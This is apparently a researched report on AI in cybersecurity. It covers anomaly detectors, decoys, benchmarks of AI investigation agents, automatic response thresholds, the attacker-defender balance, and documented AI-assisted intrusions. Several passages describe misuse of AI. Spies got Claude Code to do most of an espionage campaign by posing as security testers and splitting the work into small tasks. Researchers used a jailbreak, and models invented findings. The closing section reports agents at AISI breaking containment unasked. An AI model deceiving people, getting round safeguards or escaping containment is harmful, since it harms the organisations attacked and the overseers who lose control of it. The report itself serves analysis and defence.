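A detector trained on last spring's activity will be partly wrong about what is normal by autumn, because staff change jobs, the company installs new software and a merger brings in hundreds of accounts with different patterns of use. If these changes raised the false alarm rate in the CERT example from 1% to 1.6%, there would be nearly 200,000 more false alarms, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

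The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent activity, but that activity may include the intruder's. Axelsson listed as a known weakness of anomaly detection that an attacker can train the system to treat an attack as normal. A thief who copies five drawings a day in the first month, ten in the second and twenty in the third might never stray far from the latest baseline. Frequent retraining keeps the baseline current but lets a patient thief shape it. Comparing each account with an older, fixed period as well as with last month would expose some of this slow growth, though it would also flag an honest employee whose job has grown.

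Intruders can also imitate normal behaviour from the start. If they use the company's own administration tools during office hours and copy no more than the account's owner would, there is little unusual activity to detect. Working this way slows them down and limits what they can take, so a detector can be useful even when it raises no alarm. These limits matter less to a spy who can wait a year than to a ransomware gang that wants to be paid quickly.

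Other intruders avoid the detector by staying on firewalls, routers and similar devices, which seldom run monitoring software. Kutscher describes spies who use these devices' own packet-recording functions to capture passwords and sensitive data passing through, so they don't need to touch a laptop or server. Some of their malware runs only in the device's memory yet survives a restart and many attempts to remove it. The devices have little storage, so investigators may find few traces.

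Training can't help a detector find events that leave no record. If a detector has 99% recall but its telemetry covers only half of what an intruder does, it will find at most about half of the malicious events. Kutscher advises companies to send the logs from network devices to central storage, keep them well beyond 90 days and check them for unusual access. For the valve maker, whose firewall may keep its logs for only a day or a week, this would probably help more than a better model.

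### Decoys

A trap that honest people have no reason to touch can also produce believable alarms. The valve maker could put a folder of false drawings on its server, or create an administrator account that nobody uses. Amazon's decoy servers, which recorded the first known PHP2Shell attempt, work similarly.

The base-rate calculation shows why decoys can work well even if they miss most attacks. Suppose a decoy catches only one in ten malicious activities in the CERT data, but goes off for only one harmless activity in ten million. It would raise about 730 true alarms and 3 false ones, for a precision above 99%. The detector with 99% recall finds nearly ten times as many malicious activities, but also raises 327,600 false alarms. The decoy's rates are invented, and its real false alarm rate would depend on where it sits. Curious employees open folders with interesting names, and backup programs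 and virus scanners open every file they can find, so the IT department would have to set the decoy to ignore the programs it knows about.

Decoys also need no training data, and changes in how people work hardly affect them. An intruder who knows that a company uses decoys has to treat every tempting file with suspicion, which slows the attack. But decoys work best against people who have to search. They are less likely to catch an engineer who wants to steal the drawings she works on every week, because she already knows where the real ones are.

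## Can AI investigate and respond without waiting for people?

Nobody at the valve maker looked at its alerts until the next morning, so even a believable alarm from a decoy at 10:31 on Monday night would have done little good. An AI agent could have read the alert, searched the logs and cut a laptop off the network within minutes. Whether to let it do so depends on how often such agents are right and how much harm their mistakes do.

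### How much time a defender has

In Mandiant's cases, the median time for one criminal group to hand access to another has fallen from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, so defenders have lost a useful warning. When the gap was longer, an analyst who dealt with a minor alert during the same shift could often remove the first group before the more dangerous one arrived.

A defender still has more than 22 seconds to respond, because attackers don't steal or encrypt anything during the hand-off. They typically take hours to try to access the directory server, and even the fast ransomware group that Microsoft describes needed about a day. Single steps can be too quick for a person to interrupt, as Elastic's AI-run intruder showed, but a response within ten minutes would have prevented the theft of the valve maker's drawings, which came days later.

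The time of day is a bigger problem for small firms. Attackers launch most ransomware outside business hours, when a company with four IT staff has nobody watching its systems. For the valve maker, automatic response would mainly do the work of a night shift it can't afford. Speed will matter more if attackers hand more of their work to AI.

### How an agent handles an alert

Suppose the 10:31 alert, which names a suspicious file on the purchasing clerk's laptop, had gone to an agent. The agent writes its own search of the company's logs and uses the result to decide what to look for next. It might look up which account created the file and find the 7:30 sign-in from a rented server abroad. A search for other activity from the same laptop would then turn up the remote desktop session on the directory server. The agent then either closes the alert or escalates it to a person. If the company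 lets it act, it can also disable accounts, end their open sessions and isolate the laptop by blocking its network connections.

Any of these steps can go wrong, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through ordinary monitoring software. They then gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They tested five common ways of organising the model's work, from one quick pass to repeated searching and self-checking. All five wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The quick pass did best, and the method that used the most computing did worst.

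The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking the model to check its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one method, self-checking corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong.

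Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three agents. One investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the five earlier methods did. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and, judging by its published scores, escalated about 12 harmless ones.

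The improvement is large, but the researchers designed the system after studying mistakes on the same alerts. Also, two detection rules, both about failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten the new system. Nobody would know in advance to pick those rules, but a test that such a simple filter could pass is weak evidence of how the system would handle someone quietly stealing data.

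### Guided questions and open hunting

In threat hunting, a defender looks for intruders without an alert to show where to start. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on this task. The models searched databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, in which recordings from a collection of 106 attack procedures were hidden, and had to give the exact time of every malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events, and no run by any model found them all.

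Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI agents to security teams. The company's press release reports a much higher figure, with Opus 4.6 finding an average of 46% of attack evidence "per MITRE tactic". MITRE, a US non-profit, sorts attackers' actions into tactics by purpose, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* shortened this to "46% success". Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives both measures, a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of events found. The small difference between 4.49% and 3.8% probably comes from a later set of runs.

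Both figures can be right, because an average over tactics gives a rare tactic as much weight as a common one. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 malicious events, 900 from one tactic and 10 from each of ten others. An agent that finds none of the 900 and half the events from each of the other ten tactics has found 5% of all events, but its average per tactic is 45%.

One correct event can be enough to raise the alarm, so 3.8% understates the agent's ability to detect an intruder. But removing an intruder requires finding every account and machine they used, and 46% overstates the agent's ability to do that. Chona and colleagues set a pass mark of half the events in every tactic, which Opus 4.6 reached in 5 of 13 tactics. According to Black Hat MEA, some models also treated the task as complete and stopped before using all 50 permitted searches.

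Scores are far higher when someone asks the agent specific questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions from a public exercise by Splunk, which sells log-search software. The questions concern a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with the logs and 50.0% with only the questions. The exercise dates from 2017, so the model may well have seen the answers in training, and Kassianik and colleagues warn against treating such scores as skill at live investigation. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% with the logs but only 14.6% without them, so it must have earned most of its points by investigating.

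Guidance makes the task easier. An agent asked which address scanned the network learns from the question that a scan took place and roughly which records to search. It also knows it can stop once it finds that address. A hunter doesn't know whether anything happened, or how many events remain to be found. Splunk's exercise helped even more, because after a wrong answer the agent received a hint that reduced its score, and 23 of the questions came with answers to earlier ones.

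*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove some of this help by rewording questions so that an agent first had to check whether there had been a scan. Across 25 incidents with 229 questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got an average of 82% right, the best of 11 models, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. An early failure often led to wrong answers later, because an agent that can't extract a malicious file can't analyse it.

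*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a starting alert, a question and 57 tables of logs from simulated attacks in Microsoft's cloud. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 on 589 questions, about twice the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These scores include partial credit. For example, a wrong answer that contains the clue one step before the solution earns 0.4.

Later models do much better with less help. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents three leads, two of them harmless, and asked them to reconstruct everything the attacker had done. Attack records made up less than 0.07% of the logs. GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 75.5% of the attacker's actions that could be proved from the logs, compared with an average of 44.3% for the eleven models tested. Its reports cited enough evidence for only 48.2%, so it often left out proof it had found.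 It took a median of about eight minutes per case.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Best model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chona and colleagues | Logs only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% of malicious events |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Three leads, two of them harmless | GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% of provable actions found, 48.2% documented |
| Wu and colleagues | An alert and a question | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606, with partial credit |
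| Jajodia and colleagues | A series of questions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% of answers, 8 of 25 incidents complete |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Questions, hints and some earlier answers | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% of points |

The models and the scoring differ too much for a ranking. GPT-6 Astra is also much newer than Opus 4.6, so it is risky to quote the 3.8% as a limit on what AI can do now. Nobody seems to have published a result for GPT-6 Astra on open hunting.

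Ordinary software can supply some of the missing guidance by taking the model through an investigation in a fixed order. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that such a system succeeded in 85.1% of investigations with its weakest model, while a less structured agent succeeded in 61.1% with its strongest. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also found that set steps worked better than open-ended reasoning. These results support Simbian's general argument that a model needs good software around it, but the press release describes no test behind the 95% accuracy that Simbian claims for its own product.

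### False accusations and refusals

The agents in Tsegai's test closed alerts too readily, but models can also flag too much harmless activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on the logs of 51 attacks and ordinary activities. In a triage test built on DARPA recordings, every model spotted all five attacks, but the models also flagged between 8% and 80% of the harmless blocks of log. Those blocks covered less than seven minutes of activity in total, and even the two models that flagged the fewest raised 12 false alarms. Half of the harmless blocks came from moments when another detector had raised a false alarm, which made them harder to classify than usual.

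Unusual names and bursts of activity often misled the models. When they identified a real attack, their explanations were mostly accurate, which should help a person check the verdict quickly. Changing the instructions helped some models and hurt others, so a company has to measure false alarms with its own model, instructions and logs.

An agent may also refuse to help. Model developers train their systems to refuse requests that look like hacking, and defenders' requests can look that way because they handle the same malicious code as attackers. In Kassianik's test, Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts at the defensive questions. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, before GPT-5 would complete all their scenarios, and the valve maker couldn't sensibly depend on a jailbreak at three in the morning.

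Hosted models can change as well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% on Splunk's questions in one run and 78.8% in a later one, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Kassianik and colleagues can't tell whether the verification caused the drop. A company could avoid such changes by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. On the related task of writing detection rules, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that the best open-weight models matched the best closed ones.

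### Stopping an intruder and cleaning up

Isolating a laptop stops whoever is using it, but the laptop isn't safe to reconnect until someone removes everything the intruder left behind. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disk copies of ten compromised cloud machines and the alerts from a security product. The models had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning.

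The models dealt fairly well with problems that an alert had flagged. They were worse at searching the disk for other problems, and on average detected only 58.8% of the hidden ways for an attacker to get back in, such as a scheduled task that restarts the malware. Their repair plans were weaker still. The models tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone, and none found and planned repairs for every problem on even one machine.

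These results are a reason to trust an agent to impose a temporary block before trusting it to lift one. Isolating a laptop by mistake inconveniences the laptop's owner, but if the agent wrongly declares the laptop clean, the intruder can get back in when staff have probably stopped looking.

### When to act without asking

The rule for when an alarm justifies an action also applies to an agent. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack, $p$, is above $C/(C+L)$, where $C$ is the cost of a needless action and $L$ is the loss the action would prevent. Suppose an attack that stopped the valve maker's factory would cost $2 million. If isolating a group of office computers needlessly costs $20,000, the company should do it when the probability of an attack is above 1%. If the only effective action is to halt production at a cost of $500,000, the probability must be above 20%.

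This rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a company can also wait for a person. Let $w$ be the share of the loss that happens during the wait, and assume the person then decides correctly. Waiting costs $pwL$ on average, so the agent should act on its own only when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+wL}$$

In the table below, 1% of the loss happens if someone responds within ten minutes, and 90% happens if nobody looks until morning. Both percentages are invented.

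| Action | Someone answers in ten minutes | Nobody looks until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate office computers ($20,000) | 50% | 1.1% |
| Halt production ($500,000) | 96% | 22% |

If an alert has a 10% chance of being real, the agent should therefore wait for a person at three in the afternoon but isolate the computers itself at three in the morning. The company can also reduce $C$ by making the action easy to undo. Isolating one laptop until the on-call administrator has checked it causes very little disruption, so the agent can do it on weak evidence.

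For a realistic $p$, the formula should use the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be real rather than a language model's stated confidence. $L$ also shrinks if the action comes too late or misses its target. Isolating the clerk's laptop at 10:31 wouldn't have removed the intruder from the directory server, so the agent would have had to disable the forgotten administrator account as well.

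Closing an alert is an automatic decision too, and it can be the more dangerous one. If a person's check costs $20 and a missed attack costs $2 million, an agent should close an alert without that check only when the chance of an attack is below 0.001%. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a real security operations centre where 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, if an agent missed 40.4% of attack alerts, as the best of the five methods in Tsegai's test did, each alert it closed would have about a 0.004% chance of coming from an attack, which is too high. If it missed 3.1%, the chance would be about 0.0003%, which is low enough. This standard is strict, because most attacks set off several alerts and the agent needs to catch only one of them in time.

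### Automatic isolation and the CrowdStrike outage

Security products already isolate machines and accounts without waiting for human approval. In October 2023, Microsoft said that its Defender software had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption by attackers since that August by automatically blocking compromised accounts. Microsoft sells Defender, and the figure counts only successes. Customers would also need to know how many legitimate users the feature locked out to judge it.

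The best-known failure of fast defensive software came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the Windows kernel, where it can monitor more activity and is harder for intruders to switch off. One of the update's new detection rules made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then, and many kept crashing until someone manually deleted the faulty file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

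AI had no part in this, and no detector mistook an honest user for an intruder, but an agent that responds to attacks needs similar privileges and speed. The threshold above is based on separate mistakes, each of which isolates one laptop. But a fault in software that every machine shares can disable all of them together, including those that staff need for the repair. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program but not these detection rules, which the company sent to everyone at once to counter new threats quickly. It has since begun releasing them in stages.

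A simple precaution is to cap what the agent can do alone. The valve maker might require a person's approval for the agent to isolate more than five machines an hour, or to isolate the backup system at all. Staff should also be able to reverse the agent's actions without relying on it. The cap would help against attackers who deliberately set off false alarms to make a company lock out its own employees. Attackers can also put instructions to the agent in file names or web requests, which then appear in the logs it reads. Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool a language model.

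### Full autonomy or human approval

Human approval is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The valve maker's administrator was shown the true alert and closed it. Someone woken at three in the morning will probably accept whatever the agent recommends, much as Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its requests. An agent can finish a complicated investigation in eight minutes, and Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per question in Kassianik's test, not counting the log system it searched. Many small firms have no night analyst, so without an agent nobody would respond.

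However, people know things that the logs don't record. An administrator may remember that the company has hired someone to test its defences this week, or that the clerk is on holiday in the country where the strange sign-in originated. Many companies may also rely on the same model, so a mistake that one analyst would make once could happen in thousands of places on the same night. Somebody also has to look for the rest of an attack when the best model documents only half of it.

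Someone also has to take responsibility when an automatic defender shuts down a system by mistake. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it put at more than $500 million, but CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. A company that buys an automatic defender should expect to bear most of the cost of the defender's mistakes. This is a good reason for a named manager to decide in advance which actions the agent may take, on which machines and on how much evidence.

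The valve maker would probably do best to approve small, reversible actions in advance and leave the rest to people. At 10:31 the agent would disable the two accounts, isolate the laptop and phone whoever is on call. That person would decide whether to halt production, and later whether the machines are clean. An agent that can disable accounts is a tempting target for attackers, so the company should let it block access but not grant it.

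## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The valve maker's intruder could use an agent too. Even if AI made attackers and defenders ten times as productive, it wouldn't be obvious which side would benefit more, because they do different work and their mistakes have different consequences.

Attackers can tolerate failure more easily than defenders. Someone who tries a thousand companies needs only one of them to have left something open, and a failed exploit wastes only a little computing time. A faulty patch can stop a factory, so a careful company tests it and gets a manager's approval before installing it. Attackers can skip such checks and use a new model on the day it comes out, even if it makes mistakes.

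These advantages shrink once an attacker is inside a network, because the attacker then needs several successes in a row and each failed sign-in may set off an alert. Defenders can also read their own code and logs, while an intruder has to work out how the network fits together. Defenders can run an attacker's model against a copy of their own systems before anyone else does, and sometimes they get the strongest models first, as Glasswing's partners did. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, judges in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them do more and respond faster, but that newer models may help attackers more.

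### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software flaws, a program contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them at random, and the defender finds $D$ at random and fixes them all. The defender misses any given flaw with probability $1 - D/N$, so the attacker ends up with

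$$S = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

usable zero-days. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, because hardly anything is left that the defender hasn't fixed. More investment therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a thin defensive line leaves gaps to attack and a large enough army fills them.

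In the model, the two sides search independently and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might lead them to. Three organisations reported the same PHP flaw within two weeks, which is a small piece of evidence for this view.

The assumption that defenders fix everything they find is more doubtful. If they fix only a share $q$ in time, the attacker has $A(1 - qD/N)$ usable flaws. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws. Its last column sets $q$ to 12%, the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that had a known patch in November.

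| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |

If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the attacker's total never falls, however hard both sides search. The 12% figure is too low as a forecast because it leaves out later and unannounced fixes. But a project that fixes only one report in eight can't expect to reach the stage that favours defence. Mozilla can, because it quickly fixed the flaws Mythos Preview found.

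The theory is hard to refute because anyone can explain a disappointing result by saying the program had more flaws than expected. A second search of Firefox by a model as strong as Mythos Preview would still be informative. If it found another few hundred flaws in the old code, the turning point would be far off. If stable, heavily repaired programs kept yielding flaws at the same rate for years, the idea of a turning point would have little practical use.

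### Delays, errors and the near term

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected existing arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and considered how AI would change each one. The main effects fall into five areas.

| Area | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
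|---|---|---|
| The systems people use | More code to protect, and AI components that are themselves vulnerable | Fewer connections to monitor and fewer human weak points |
| Hardening | Flaws found faster than anyone can fix them | Cleaner code, faster patching and more realistic tests |
| Tactics | Faster reconnaissance and exploit writing, with less supervision | Faster analysis of malicious code, and more computing power than an intruder can use unnoticed |
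| Incentives | More people able to attack, and fewer clues to who they are | Better use of scattered evidence to identify attackers |
| Conflicts and crises | More attempts, prepared sooner | A chance to inspect captured attack agents |

Lohn doesn't think these add up to one answer. If AI made all cyber activity cheaper, for instance, defenders might gain because they spend more, unless attackers used their savings to attack more often. He does think defenders have an underused advantage in their ability to impose delays. A system can limit the rate of suspicious requests, or ask a person to confirm before it deletes or encrypts important files. These measures delay an honest user by a few seconds but take away most of the speed of an agent that makes hundreds of requests a second.

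Lohn is more worried about reliability, because defenders have to do huge numbers of simple tasks without errors, while attackers can tolerate errors and depend more on new ideas. AI developers get more credit for new abilities than for consistency, which favours attackers.

Lohn's hopes would look much weaker if evidence showed that agents get through well-layered, rate-limited networks almost as easily as weak ones. He seems to have become more worried. In May 2025 he wrote that layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was arguing that AI-assisted hacking threatens to break down those defences, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

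Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) predict more firmly, in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, that attackers will gain more in the short term. One reason is that most defensive tools also work for attack. For example, an agent that can install patches across a network can install malware the same way. Another reason is that installing a fix takes much longer than using an exploit. They also suggest that attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program because AI searches are partly random, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model.

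Guo and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards defenders in the longer term, as defenders may get early access to models, automatic patches and software with mathematical proofs of security. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took specialists tens of person-years, but AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

In April 2025 they found that most AI attacks on software happened only in research, and that AI had done little to help fix flaws. Both observations are already out of date. The main prediction is harder to check, because "short term" has no end date. It would count against the prediction if successful break-ins fell over the next few years while attackers made heavy use of AI, or if fixes reached slow organisations in days instead of months.

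### What models can do on a practice network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

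Those ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network in important ways. The model started with access to the network, the builders had put in a route for it to find, there were no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

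The result should worry anyone relying on barriers alone, because the models found weaknesses that the range's builders hadn't put there. But barriers are different from people who respond to an attack, so a range can measure a model's chances against a staffed company only if someone is trying to remove the model and detection can end the attempt. The valve maker, whose alerts go to a shared inbox, is more like the undefended ranges.

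AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. An attacker using those models would face refusals, monitoring and the risk of a ban. Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove them and run the model unobserved. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested models on 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave improper help 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. All three authors work for Scale AI, which sells model testing.

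Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on AISI's tests in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That delay is the time defenders have to use the strongest models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If that delay held, open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview was in April would have arrived between August and November. AISI warns that its measurement can't be used to predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

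Cost won't hold attackers back much. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed spies using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

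The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use.

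The spies kept an approval process, but it was very quick. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also decided which stolen passwords Claude could use and which data to take. So even attackers want some human control, but they can approve an attack much faster than a company can approve a patch it has to test.

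The spies hid the purpose of the campaign for a while by splitting up the tasks, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. An AI supplier can spot an attack that its victims have missed, which most comparisons of attackers and defenders leave out. This defence wouldn't have worked if the spies had been running an open-weight model on their own machines.

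Claude also made mistakes that slowed the spies down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its "critical" discoveries were public information. The spies had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Still, errors do less harm to attackers than to defenders.

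### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it.

One was a Russian-linked espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and, when one detected it, altered and rebuilt it until it got through. This weakens the case for signatures, even ones that AI writes within minutes, because the attacker can replace a file just as quickly. It is harder to disguise what the malware does after it arrives, such as reading a browser's stored passwords.

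Criminals moved quickly too. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also used AI agents to do nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

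A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude agents search firewalls and similar devices for flaws around the clock. The agents took apart the devices' software, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously unknown WordPress flaw, and it worked on at least four websites.

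Google had a similar case in May 2026. Its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that there are probably many more such exploits. That is plausible, but he gave no count.

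Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Kutscher wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. That view was reasonable then, even with the espionage campaign, because a handful of breaches is a very small share of a year's total. It is now partly out of date, because by August 2026 spies, criminals and a lone activist had all used AI to run real intrusions. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, some of these breaches probably wouldn't have happened without AI.

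However, nobody has shown that AI now causes most breaches. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and multifactor authentication or better care of secret keys might have stopped them. Anthropic also published only its most notable cases, and it sees only what people do with Claude. An attacker using an open-weight model privately wouldn't appear in its data, so the number of AI-run attacks could be much higher than the number published.

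Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. Attacks up to August are therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with an unrestricted model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### A cloud company, a hospital and a volunteer project

A large cloud company has nearly every advantage that Lohn lists for defenders. It owns much of its code, keeps detailed logs, employs engineers who can repair flaws, and can install a fix on its own servers without waiting for customers. It can also attack its own systems to find flaws before intruders do. AISI did this on a small scale when it used frontier models for two weeks to search a test version of its own cloud platform. It found and fixed several real problems.

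An essay in Lawfare, based on evidence up to early 2025, argues that AI changes least when state-backed attackers target large, rich organisations. These organisations have more data, and AI models usually work better with more data. The confirmed victims of the 2025 espionage campaign included major technology companies, which is a reason for caution. Even so, large, rich organisations are the defenders most likely to find and fix most of their flaws before attackers use them. AI probably helps them more than it helps their attackers, provided they keep their own agents and the agents' credentials secure.

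A hospital is in a much worse position because it runs other companies' software, often on equipment that staff can't restart during treatment. Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to deploy a fix, according to Guo and colleagues. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models, so attackers could get today's best abilities without safeguards in less than half of those 471 days. Early access to a model won't help a hospital that can't install the resulting patches.

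*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's good news for defenders applies only to organisations that invest in security, since an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Money is part of the problem, and CNAS lists the rising cost of running the best models among the developments that could favour attackers. A hospital has to pay that cost from its budget, whereas one of the ShinyHunters attackers ran further attacks for about three weeks on an AI key stolen from a victim.

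For hospitals, then, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at present. Having suppliers install fixes, ideally without a restart, and keeping old equipment off the internet would change this more than buying a sophisticated detector. Lohn also recommends keeping manual ways of working so that staff can carry on when the computers fail. The valve maker has similar problems, but it can shut its factory for an evening to install fixes.

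A volunteer software project has good access to AI but too few people. Programmes such as Glasswing and Patch the Planet give it some of the best flaw-finding models, which few hospitals could use on their suppliers' code. But its code is public, so attackers can search it just as thoroughly and study each patch as soon as it appears. A project whose volunteers can spare only two evenings a week may stay in the right-hand column of the table, where more searching by both sides only gives attackers more flaws to use.

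A volunteer-run software project would gain more from paid maintainers or ready-made patches than from another list of flaws. With that help, it could do better than many companies. If flaws go unfixed for lack of help, the harm spreads widely, because cloud companies and hospitals both run software that volunteers maintain.

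## Does containment hold when an agent works against it?

Criminals and spies tell their agents to break in, but an operator's own agent can also do so unasked, as several did in July 2026 during tests at AISI. Those tests and similar incidents at Anthropic are better evidence on containment than any design paper, because some of the agents spent many hours looking for any way to finish their task.

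### The AISI test of July 2026

To compare two of its practice networks, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. Both choices were common in tests of a model's maximum capabilities.

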